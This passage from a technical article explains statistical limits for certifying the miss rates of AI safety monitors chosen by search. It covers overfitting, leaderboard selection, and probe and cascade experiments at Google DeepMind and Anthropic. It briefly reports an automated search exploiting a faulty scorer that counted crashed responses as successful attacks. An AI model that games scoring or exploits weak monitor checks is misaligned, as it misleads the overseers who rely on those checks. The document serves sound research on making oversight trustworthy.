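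The difficulty is the number of prompts. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰ prompts of 200 tokens. Treating them all as equally likely gives a logarithm of 2,303, and Hoeffding's inequality adds

√( (2,303 + 3.0) / 4,000 ) ≈ 76 percentage points.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, so most of the risk δ goes to prompts that no search would return. A language model can supply better weights, because it assigns a probability to every possible text and a much higher one to sensible text than to gibberish. A text with probability 2⁻ᵇ takes b bits to encode. If the 200-token prompt takes an average of 3 bits per token, it takes 600 bits in total. The logarithm of its inverse probability is then 600 · ln 2 = 416, and the margin falls to 32 points.

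| How the developer encodes the prompt | Bits | Points added by Hoeffding's inequality | Exact limit with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all equally likely | 3,322 | 76 | 70% |
| 200 tokens at 3 bits each | 600 | 32 | 22% |
| Up to five replacements in a 200-token prompt written in advance | 121 | 14.8 | 7.0% |
| 20 tokens at 3 bits each | 60 | 10.6 | 4.6% |

In the third row, each replacement specifies one of 200 positions and one of 100,000 tokens. The original prompt adds nothing to the bound because the developer wrote it before seeing the sample. The bound is therefore lower for searches that make small changes to a good starting prompt. Even so, all four limits are well above the 2.37% for 10,000 prompts listed in advance.

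Weights must not depend on the sample, so the language model that supplies them must not have learned from the harmful transcripts, and the developer must fix any instructions it receives before the search. The instructions may still describe the monitor's task in detail, which should shorten the encodings of sensible monitor prompts.

A long prompt raises the error bound less when there is more data. With a million labelled cases, the 600-bit prompt adds only 1.4 points under Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 cases, the prompt would have to be about 17 bits long to match the five-round search's certificate, which is fewer than six tokens at 3 bits each.

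### Restricting the feedback

The number of possible paths depends on how much the searcher learns from the sample. A third party could therefore hold the transcripts and release only limited information about each score. The Ladder, a method that Blum and Hardt developed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it improves significantly on the previous best.

Suppose the developer submits 10,000 monitors to a simple leaderboard of this kind, which starts at 100 misses and announces a new record only when a submission reaches the next multiple of ten. The developer learns only when the record first reached each of ten levels, which allows about 3 × 10³³ different histories. The logarithm of this number is 77, so the exact limit for a winner with 20 misses is 6.6%. If the leaderboard announced every improvement, even of one miss, there would be 100 levels, the logarithm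 would be 558 and the limit would be 28%. If it announced all 10,000 scores, this calculation would give no useful limit.

The searcher may use any strategy, even one designed to exploit the leaderboard, as long as the leaderboard is their only source of information about the sample. A developer who reads the transcripts a classifier missed violates this condition.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues restricts feedback by adding noise. It relies on differential privacy, which requires that changing any one case in the data barely changes the probability of any output of a randomised procedure. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each candidate's average on an open data set with its average on a hidden holdout set. If the two are close, the searcher receives the open-data average and learns little about the holdout. If they differ too much, the searcher receives the holdout average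 with random noise added. The holdout's owner must fix in advance the number of queries and the number of times the algorithm may reveal a noisy holdout average.

This guarantee also holds for any strategy for choosing candidates, as long as the searcher sees the holdout only through the algorithm, but it requires a very large sample. De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, calculate that the theorem requires about 3.7 million holdout cases for ten queries, with an error of at most five points, 90% confidence and one revealed holdout answer. Their formula gives about 8.4 million for 10,000 queries at 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures from the proponents of a rival method, so Thresholdout may work with far fewer cases in practice. But a certificate has to rest on the theorem, which requires far more than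 2,000 transcripts.

### Tracking complexity as candidates arrive

De Stefani and Upfal's method, RadaBound, returns exact scores until the risk of overfitting becomes too high. It estimates the Rademacher complexity by simulation, using the same sign patterns throughout and storing the largest sum so far for each, so a new candidate requires only one more sum per pattern. RadaBound stops when twice this estimate plus a confidence margin exceeds the error the user will tolerate. With 2,000 transcripts, 32 sign patterns and 95% confidence, the margin alone is about 4.3 points.

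Tests of RadaBound used a greedy search that added one feature at a time to a simple classifier, with 4,000 holdout cases. In one experiment, the labels were random, so any apparent improvement was overfitting. At 90% confidence, RadaBound allowed 115 queries when the measured accuracy could differ from the accuracy on fresh data by up to five points, but only five queries when the tolerance was three points. A version that relies on a large-sample approximation allowed 67 queries with a tolerance of 3.5 points. The method reportedly stopped before the measured accuracy went outside the tolerance.

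They also claim that the guarantee makes no assumption about how the searcher chooses candidates. The voting attack casts doubt on this. The vote is one more candidate after the 1,000 worthless monitors, and it matches random signs no better than they do. By Massart's lemma, the complexity of all 1,001 candidates and their negatives is at most about 6.4 points, so RadaBound would continue with a tolerance of about 17 points, even though the vote's optimism is 21 points.

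The weak step in the proof seems to be that it bounds the error over the scored candidates as if their list had been fixed before the sample was drawn. But the searcher built the vote from the sample, and would have built a different one from a different sample. For the bound to be safe, its complexity term would have to cover the votes the searcher might have submitted, as the union bound did with its count of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The experiments cannot settle this, because their greedy search was not designed to exploit the scores. RadaBound therefore looks more useful as a warning of overfitting than as a guarantee against every searcher.

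### When the class itself depends on the data

Sometimes the class being searched itself depends on the sample. A developer might use the transcripts to choose how to rescale a model's internal activations, and then search for the best probe on the rescaled values. Foster, Greenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, divide such procedures into two stages, which use the sample first to choose a class of classifiers and then to choose one classifier from that class.

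Their bounds depend on how much the class changes when one data point changes. A procedure is β-stable if, after any such change, every classifier in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most β on every possible case. The bounds also use a Rademacher complexity defined on two independent samples, S and T. Each position in the samples gets a random sign, and where the sign is −1, the point in T replaces the point in S. The altered S determines the class, so the class changes with the signs as it would with the data. The complexity measures how well this class fits the same signs on T.

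This framework gives the ordinary Rademacher bound if the class never changes, and a familiar bound based on the stability of the learning algorithm if the class always contains a single classifier. Foster and colleagues apply it to several procedures between these extremes, such as learning a stable representation of the data and then training a classifier on it, or training a complex classifier and then finding a simpler one that imitates it.

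For monitors, this notion of stability requires a graded loss. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, two monitors whose losses differ by less than 1 on every case must make the same errors. If β is below 1, changing one transcript therefore leaves the set of error patterns unchanged, and changing the transcripts one by one shows that the class doesn't depend on the sample at all. The developer would have to use a loss that changes gradually with the monitor's score, like the partial error count for probes, and accept the margin this requires.

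### Rademacher terms for agent harnesses

Some recent searches modify an entire program instead of a single prompt, such as an agent harness, the software that controls a language model's instructions, memory and tools. In *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent revises a harness after reading the harness's scores and records of its runs. A second agent looks for changes to the benchmark's format that reduce the improvement without changing the tasks.

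Their theory includes a Rademacher complexity for all the harnesses and format changes that the search could consider, and it requires both classes to be fixed before anyone sees the tasks. The coding agent can still adapt to the scores, because the class contains everything it might write, but the complexity of such a class could be very large. The theorem on when the search can stop requires

2 · complexity + √( 8 · ln(8/α) / n ) < γ ≤ 1,

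where α is the risk of error, n is the number of search tasks and γ is a margin that the developer chooses. In the experiments on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US government financial documents, each of the two search sets contained 49 tasks. At α = 0.05, the square root is already 0.91, so the complexity would have to be below 0.045. A single harness that solves about two thirds of the tasks exceeds this on its own, because the definition takes absolute values. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a search of this size, although it could with many more tasks.

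Zhu and colleagues freeze the selected harness and test it on a fresh sample, so their final evaluation does not rely on this term. The sample has only 76 tasks, however. With two versions of the benchmark and α = 0.05, their theorem subtracts about 37 percentage points from the measured improvement. That improvement was less than one point on the original version.

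## How the bounds compare with measured errors

A bound is loose if it is far above the selected classifier's error rate on new cases. Researchers measure the gap by setting aside some labelled cases, computing the bound without them, and then testing the classifier on them. The error on these held-out cases only estimates the true error, and it can be off by several percentage points when the data set is small.

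### Limits and held-out errors on small data sets

Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, computed error bounds at 99% confidence for 29 combinations of a data set and a learning program. They set aside a tenth of each data set to measure the error and averaged the results over ten random splits.

The simplest method trains a classifier on 90% of the remaining cases and applies the exact binomial limit to its errors on the other 10%. A second method, based on bagging, draws ten random resamples of the labelled cases and trains a classifier on each. It tests each classifier on the roughly 37% of cases left out of its resample, then averages the ten limits. The averaged limit applies to a randomised classifier, which picks one of the ten classifiers at random for each new case. The PAC-Bayes margin bound needs no test cases and limits the error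 of a linear classifier whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones.

Each cell in this table gives the held-out error, followed by the limit:

| Problem | Fresh sample | Bagging | PAC-Bayes margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit a zero? (full data set) | 0.29% / 0.46% | 0.29% / 0.43% | 0.74% / 2.52% |
| The same problem with 10,000 examples | 0.57% / 1.21% | 0.60% / 1.02% | 1.62% / 5.75% |
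| Breast cancer | 1.45% / 11.55% | 1.88% / 8.60% | 8.12% / 25.61% |
| Heart disease | 20.37% / 50.10% | 23.33% / 36.56% | 42.59% / 52.69% |

Even the fresh-sample bounds are far above the measured errors on the two medical data sets, because each set has only a few hundred examples. Bagging gave a lower bound than the fresh sample in 21 of the 29 combinations, but often for a less accurate classifier. The PAC-Bayes bound was higher than the fresh-sample bound on all eight problems where it applied.

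The comparison doesn't include a Rademacher bound, but the confidence term in the textbook form of that bound is easy to calculate. It is 5.1 percentage points with 9,000 labelled cases and 99% confidence. For the digit problem with 10,000 examples, that term alone is more than four times the fresh-sample limit.

Most developers want to deploy one classifier trained on all the labelled cases rather than a randomised one. Kääriäinen and Langford limit its error by taking the limit for the randomised classifier and adding an upper limit on how often the two disagree, estimated from unlabelled cases. This raises the bagging limit for the smaller digit problem from 1.02% to 1.78%. On heart disease, the PAC-Bayes limit rises to 113%. The method is less useful for certifying a miss rate, because the disagreement must be measured on harmful transcripts, and identifying those requires labelling.

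Langford found a similar pattern for support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on only some of the training cases. He split each of eight problems, with 145 to 1,428 examples, 70/30 into training and test cases. The PAC-Bayes margin bound gave useful limits, but they were not competitive with limits calculated from the test cases, even when the bound could use all the data. A sample compression bound, which treats the cases that the classifier doesn't depend on almost as if they were a test set, did not work well. The microchoice bound, applied to decision trees on a separate group of data sets, did better and was never vacuous.

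The simulations published with the self-bounding bounds on R̂ compare formulas only with each other, so they don't measure how close any bound is to a real error. They assume a million data points, 95% confidence and complexities comparable to those from Massart's lemma for a million candidates. If no candidate errs on more than 1% of the data, estimating R̂ from a single pattern of random signs requires a margin of 0.24 percentage points under McDiarmid's inequality and 0.04 under the self-bounding bound.

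### Why complexity bounds fail for large networks

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that many neural networks can fit their training sets perfectly even when the labels are random. A class of networks that can fit any labels has the highest possible empirical Rademacher complexity, like the pool with every pattern of misses, so its Rademacher bound is vacuous.

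The bound fails because it depends only on the observed error and the complexity of the class. A network trained on real labels may have no training errors and do well on new cases. Another network from the same class, trained on random labels, also has no training errors but does no better than guessing on new cases. The bound is the same for both networks, so it has to be high enough to cover the error of the second.

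One reply is that some training methods cannot fit random labels. Self-adaptive training lets a network adjust the training labels as it learns. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) reports that networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, did not fit random labels, and that their measured complexity fell towards zero as the training set grew. The paper presents this as a sign that a proof might be possible. The result is not yet a guarantee, because the estimated complexity is too low if training fails to find the best fit to the random labels.

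The problem remains unsolved for current networks. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes computing the complexity exactly as infeasible for them, and instead measures how well a network can predict random labels. This measurement is useful for studying memorisation but does not give a valid bound on the error.

Nagarajan (2021), in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, makes a more general objection to uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between true and observed error for every classifier in a class at once. The union bound and the Rademacher bound are both of this kind. Nagarajan shows that in some settings with more weights than training cases, any such bound is vacuous.

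For example, suppose each case has one informative number, +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and 200,000 noise numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. A program adds up the harmful training cases, subtracts the harmless ones and uses the result as the classifier's weights. With 2,000 training cases, the informative number moves every score 2,000 points in the right direction. The noise in a new case is almost unrelated to the noise in the training cases, so it hardly changes the score, and the classifier is almost always right.

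Reversing the signs of all the noise numbers in the training cases gives a sample that was exactly as likely as the original. The classifier's weights contain the original noise, so the reversed noise in each case pushes that case's score in the wrong direction. If the squares of the noise numbers in each case add up to 4,000, the score moves by about 4,000, and the classifier gets every reversed case wrong. So for a typical sample, the program's possible outputs include a classifier with a true error near zero and an observed error of 100%. A bound that covers all these outputs in both directions has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

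This example rules out a useful Rademacher bound. Reversing all the random signs leaves the Rademacher complexity R unchanged, so 2R limits the average of the largest gap between observed and true error in each direction. R must therefore be close to 1/2, which makes the bound vacuous even though the classifier is almost perfect. The example does not rule out a one-sided bound, which limits only how far observed error can fall below true error and is all a certificate needs.

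Nagarajan responds by estimating the error from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity, and reports that the estimates are remarkably precise. A developer could use such an estimate to check a monitor, but not to certify it.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution Q. The developer can choose Q after seeing the data, but pays a penalty that grows with its distance from a distribution P fixed in advance. In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

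kl(q ‖ p) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n.

Here q is the average observed error under Q, and p is the average true error. KL(Q ‖ P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q, and kl(q ‖ p) is the same quantity for two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The upper bound on the average true error is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

If P gives the 10,000 monitors equal weight and Q always returns the winner, KL(Q ‖ P) is ln 10,000. For 20 misses in 2,000, the limit is 3.1%, compared with 2.37% from the exact binomial calculation. If 100 monitors tied at 20 misses and Q chose among them at random for each transcript, KL(Q ‖ P) would fall to ln 100 and the limit to 2.8%. The bound is therefore tighter when many candidates do equally well, but it applies to the randomised monitor rather than to any one of the 100.

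A compression bound is an Occam's razor bound that gives a network more weight if it takes fewer bits to store. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews progress on PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the Q with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. Researchers later compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million labelled photographs. By 2022, the error bound for one of these networks was 40.9%. Most of the bounds reviewed apply to randomised networks, and good ones usually require the developer to compress the network first.

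Preprints from 2026 report much lower limits. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares distributions over data instead of over weights, so the penalty in its bound doesn't grow with the number of weights. For an image classifier with 4.2 million weights, it limits the error to 8.78% at 95% confidence, while a standard bound based on the weights gives 946.8%. The classifier's error on 10,000 held-out images was 0.82%. If the proof is correct, this is a large improvement, but the ordinary binomial limit from the same held-out images would be much lower, at about 0.98%.

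*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also uses held-out data to bound a network's error. It tests a simpler classifier, built on the network's internal representation, on that data, and then accounts for how often the two classifiers agree and how stable the result is. How tight the bound is depends on the quality of the representation rather than on the number of weights.

For language models, the bounds often limit the average prediction loss per token instead of an error rate. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses a model by encoding training data that the model generated itself. For models trained for one pass over two billion tokens, both the resulting bounds and the measured loss improved with model size. Bounds based on rounding the weights to fewer bits were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large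 Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to language models that grade the outputs of other models, a task similar to a safety monitor's.

### Fitting weights and choosing finished candidates

These bounds are hard to tighten because the training data determine millions of weights. A search over finished candidates uses much less information from the sample. Picking one of 10,000 monitors takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, however many weights each monitor has, as long as the developer fixed all the weights without using the 2,000 harmful transcripts.

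| What the 2,000 transcripts determine | Bits | Exact limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 10,000 finished monitors to use | 13.3 | 0.61% |
| 100 weights at four bits each | 400 | 13% |
| 1,000 weights at four bits each | 4,000 | 75% |
| One million weights at four bits each | 4 million | 100% |

A fixed list of 10,000 networks can produce at most 10,000 patterns of errors, even though the class of all possible networks can fit any labels. The random-label experiments therefore do not show that counting the candidates fails for a search over finished networks. But if the developer trains each monitor's weights on the same 2,000 transcripts, the list is no longer fixed and the lower rows of the table apply.

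Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model's weights on new data, falls between the two. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes only the change in the model, which is enough to reconstruct the new model from the original. Any training procedure is allowed, because the penalty depends only on the result. But even a change of 1,000 four-bit numbers would be far too large to give a useful bound with 2,000 transcripts. Prompts have the same problem on a smaller scale, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative starting distributions to get useful bounds from small samples.

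### Test sets that many people have reused

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, each choosing methods that had done well in earlier papers. Together, these choices form a long adaptive search, for which the theory gives no useful bound. Yet studies in 2019 found that this reuse had inflated test results surprisingly little.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. All the models they tested were less accurate on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. If the old scores had been mostly luck, the best-scoring models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

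Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible scores. Mania and colleagues offered an explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*: published models make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing an independent one would be.

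Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead a model needs over a competitor if its developer privately tested 27 variants and submitted the best. The required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how strongly the variants' scores were correlated. If similarity between monitors reduced their effective number from 10,000 to 2,000, roughly the same proportion as from 27 to 5, the exact limit would fall from 2.37% to about 2.2%. The reduction is small because the limit depends on the number of monitors only through its logarithm.

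The similarity between models is also easy to overestimate. For one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions combined, but only 0.46 for the score used to rank the models. That score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with under a tenth of the questions, accounted for 91% of the score's sampling variance. The models' results were much less alike on the smaller benchmark.

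The same mistake is possible with monitors. Suppose two monitors raise no false alarms and each misses 20 of the 2,000 harmful transcripts, but they never miss the same one. They still agree on 99.96% of all 100,000 transcripts. A developer who wants to know how much the monitors' similarity reduces the optimism in the miss rate has to measure similarity on the harmful transcripts alone.

### Reporting the best of many private variants

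Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

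To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about ±20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model had looked similarly good in internal tests but scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference that may be partly real.

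Their simulations also show that private testing raises the published score, but the size of the effect is unclear. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Neither figure measures optimism alone, because the simulated variants differ in true quality.

On many leaderboards, sampling noise is a larger problem than private selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to support the claim even if there had been no private selection.

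### Why the proofs allow more optimism than researchers usually find

The theory of adaptive search covers every possible searcher, including one who combines 1,000 worthless classifiers into a vote that exploits the sample. The studies of old test sets measured the work of researchers who mostly made small changes to existing models and did not try to exploit the test set. Their results are good evidence about similar searches, but they don't limit how much a different search might overfit.

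Test sets for image classification are also large compared with the number of harmful transcripts a developer is likely to have. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If 10,000 unrelated classifiers all had a true error of 5%, the lowest measured error on those images would typically be about 0.8 percentage points too low. Despite this noticeable bias, the winner's measured error would still be a reasonable guide to its true error.

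Suppose instead that the developer has only 200 harmful transcripts and 10,000 unrelated monitors, each with a true miss rate of 5%. A given monitor catches all 200 with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the chance that at least one monitor does so is about 30%. If the true miss rate were 2%, about 176 of the 10,000 monitors would have perfect scores. For a monitor with no misses, the exact limit from counting the candidates is 5.9%, which is only slightly above the true rate of 5% in the first case, though far above the observed rate of zero.

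Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this, since the optimism was much larger with 16 items than with 256. So a developer cannot assume that optimism will be as small as it was on ImageNet when a search optimises hard on a few harmful cases.

### Separating optimism from other causes

When a classifier does worse on new cases than on the selection sample, part of the drop may have nothing to do with the search. The total splits into two parts:

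error on new cases − observed error = (true error − observed error) + (error on new cases − true error),

where the true error refers to the distribution that the selection sample came from. The first bracket is the optimism. The second is the effect of a change in the kind of case, such as the slightly harder images in the new ImageNet test set.

A developer can separately measure optimism, the amount by which the selection sample understates the selected classifier's error, by setting aside a random share of the harmful transcripts before any training or search. These transcripts come from the same distribution as the selection sample, so any difference between the classifier's error rates on the two sets, beyond sampling noise, is due to optimism. If the error rate is higher still on newly collected transcripts, the cases may have changed.

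Another possible cause is leakage, which means that test items were in the training data. If the language model behind a monitor was trained on the whole collection of transcripts, the monitor may have unusually low error on both the selection sample and the transcripts set aside, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem. Testing on newly written transcripts can reveal it, but if the error rises, the developer has to check whether the cause is leakage or harder transcripts. Searching the training data for copies of the old transcripts can help settle this.

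Unlike luck or copied answers, training on similar cases may make a model better at the kind of question being tested. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. If the model did become better at Arena-style questions, a fresh sample of them would confirm the improvement, but it would not show how well the model handles anything else.

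## Experiments with safety monitors chosen by search

A developer searching for a safety monitor can now vary the design of a probe, the random seed for its training, the prompt of a language model used as a classifier, and the thresholds at which a monitor that uses little compute passes a case to one that uses more. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published comparisons of such monitors on held-out cases, but their headline results are measured error rates, without an upper bound that accounts for the search. Other researchers have certified monitors and similar systems by testing the candidates on separate data.

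### The Gemini probes

A probe scores the model's internal state at each token and combines these scores into one for the whole prompt. How it combines them matters most for long prompts. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks placed in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used only the highest scores missed none of them but flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

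The main comparison covered 13 probe variants and three Gemini models used as prompted classifiers. Eight alternative prompts for the Gemini models brought no significant improvement. The training set for most probes had 3,175 prompts, and no prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The validation set was used to set each probe's threshold and to choose the best of its 100 random starting points. It included 483 short attacks, and the test set included 918.

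Choosing the starting point on validation data did not always help. For one design, the median starting point had a weighted test error of 3.8%, the chosen one 3.5% and the best one 1.8%. The 1.8% is too low an estimate because it is the lowest of 100 test scores. For another design, the chosen starting point did slightly worse than the median.

The team also used the test results to pick a probe for further experiments. Had the probe been fixed beforehand, its miss rate of 8.58% on short attacks would give a 95% upper limit of about 10.3%. Accounting for all 16 classifiers in the comparison raises this limit by only about one percentage point, to about 11.4%, provided that earlier test results did not influence which classifiers were compared. Even without this correction, the measured miss rate is far above the 1% in the running example.

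To compare designs, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 starting points and each time picked the one with the lowest validation error. The selected probe beat a standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of these resamples. This accounts for luck in the starting points but not in the choice of test prompts.

They also built cascades, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. One cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower test error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. They plotted cost against error on test data by varying the thresholds, and argue that this is not a problem because they varied only one parameter.

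That is reasonable for a plot, but a certificate would need a correction for the number of possible threshold pairs. In a cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. With 100 possible threshold values, there are 4,950 pairs. Counting them all would raise the exact limit in the running example from 1.45% to about 2.3%.

### Letting a language model design the probe

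AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using earlier high-scoring versions as examples. Kramár and colleagues used it to reduce a weighted validation error, starting from a simple attention probe. One run generated and scored about 2,500 designs. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard attention probe. It did about as well as the selected probe, which people had designed.

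The search also exploited noise. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement in validation error came from lucky starting points, and test error improved less than validation error did. They therefore trained each design from several starting points before scoring it. This reduces the noise that the search can exploit, but it doesn't bound how far validation error still understates the true error.

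A faulty score can mislead a search even without sampling noise. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write attacks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successful attacks. A larger sample would not have fixed this error.

### Anthropic's low-cost monitors

Running a separate classifier can require a lot of extra computation, such as about 25% more when Claude 3.5 Haiku monitors Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested monitors that need less computation because they reuse the main model's computations to detect requests for help with biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

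They compared three kinds of linear probe with versions of the main model with only the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers retrained. They also trained smaller models as separate classifiers. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and the test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. They scored each monitor by how many harmful prompts it caught across false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, averaged over three training runs with the data in different orders.

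Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model. The better probes added almost no compute, and their performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Using the best low-compute monitors as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

The search covered only about a dozen designs, with three runs of each, so selection probably inflated these scores less than a search over thousands of candidates would have. Dependence between the test cases may matter more, because about 4,000 of the harmful prompts are versions of a fixed set of questions, for example translated or written in code. A monitor that fails to recognise a question may miss many versions of it, so a binomial limit that treats the prompts as independent could be too low.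 Sampling whole questions, with all their versions, would avoid this.

Choosing monitors by validation loss is also risky. The partly retrained models had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test data. A search that kept the monitor with the lowest validation loss would have rejected some of the best low-compute monitors, although a certificate for the monitor it kept could still be valid.

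### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, turns the choice of a setting into a series of hypothesis tests. A setting might be a threshold, a prompt or a complete monitor. The developer fixes the settings, a target α for the miss rate and a permitted risk δ, and then collects a calibration sample of n harmful cases that were not used to produce the settings.

For each setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true miss rate is above α. If the setting misses k of the n cases, the p-value is

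p = P( X ≤ k ), where X is binomial with n cases and miss rate α.

A low p-value means that a monitor with a true miss rate of exactly α would rarely miss so few cases. The developer then accepts settings using a procedure that has at most a δ chance of accepting any with a true miss rate above α. Because this guarantee covers all the accepted settings at once, the developer can choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

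Suppose the target is 2%, δ is 5% and there are 2,000 harmful transcripts. A monitor with 29 misses has a p-value of 0.042, and one with 20 misses has a p-value of 0.00033. Either would pass if it were the only candidate, but with 10,000 candidates the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, so both fail. The same calculation gave the winner in the running example a limit of 2.37%, above the 2% target.

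Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing δ. The developer orders the settings without looking at the calibration sample, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. With a single probe and 100 thresholds, the natural order starts with the lowest threshold, which flags the most prompts and so misses the fewest. The developer raises the threshold until it produces more than 29 misses, then keeps the last threshold that passed.

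Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give a short proof that this procedure is valid. Let B be the first bad setting in the order, meaning the first whose true miss rate is above the target. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can accept a bad setting only if B passes its test. B passes with probability at most δ, so the chance of accepting any bad setting is also at most δ.

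The proof doesn't require the miss rate to rise along the order. A poor order only makes the procedure more likely to stop early. But the developer has to fix both the order and the target in advance. Moving the monitor with the fewest calibration misses to the front would bring back the original selection problem.

### Fixed order and Bonferroni with few cases

Haroon and Fleming apply the method to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on recordings of past behaviour. They rank the recordings by a learned score of how safe each one appears, and keep those that pass a threshold for training. They then use 200 labelled recordings to try to certify that at most 25% of the kept recordings are unsafe, allowing a 10% risk of error. The certificate covers only the training data and does not guarantee that the trained system will behave safely.

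The first threshold keeps the top 15% of recordings, so only about 30 of the 200 labels are available to test it. Under the binomial approximation, a test at the full 10% level accepts the threshold if at most four of the 30 recordings are unsafe. With a Bonferroni correction for a grid of 12 thresholds, the limit would be one unsafe recording. If 10% of the recordings above the first threshold are truly unsafe, the threshold would pass 82% of the time with fixed-order testing and 18% of the time with Bonferroni.

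Bonferroni has the advantage that it can still accept another threshold if the first fails. A lower threshold keeps more recordings, so more labels are available to test it. The fixed-order procedure issues a certificate only if the first threshold passes, so it suits an ordered family of thresholds better than 10,000 unrelated monitors, unless the developer has separate data to rank the monitors first.

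The procedure certified four of 15 tasks when the target was 25%. To check the guarantee, Haroon and Fleming drew 2,000 new calibration samples for each combination of task, training run and sample size they examined. In every combination, at most 7.8% of draws led to a false certificate, below the permitted 10%.

### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, use Learn then Test to set the threshold of a cascade. A cheap probe scores every input, and a second probe predicts whether asking a larger language model, the expert, would improve the answer. During training, the target for this second probe is

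(probability the expert gives the correct label) − (probability the first probe gives it).

The cascade calls the expert when the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold, and the expert's score then replaces the probe's. An earlier method by McKenzie and colleagues sent the expert the inputs on which the probe was least certain, but the probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the expert would be more accurate. With a strong expert that could be called on 35% of inputs, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the earlier one.

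The method can guarantee a limit on either the share of expert calls or the error rate. For the error guarantee, Pona and colleagues set the limit at 20% with the strong expert and 22% with a weak one, and allowed a 10% risk of exceeding it. They had 1,586 test cases from four data sets, covering online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and tool use.

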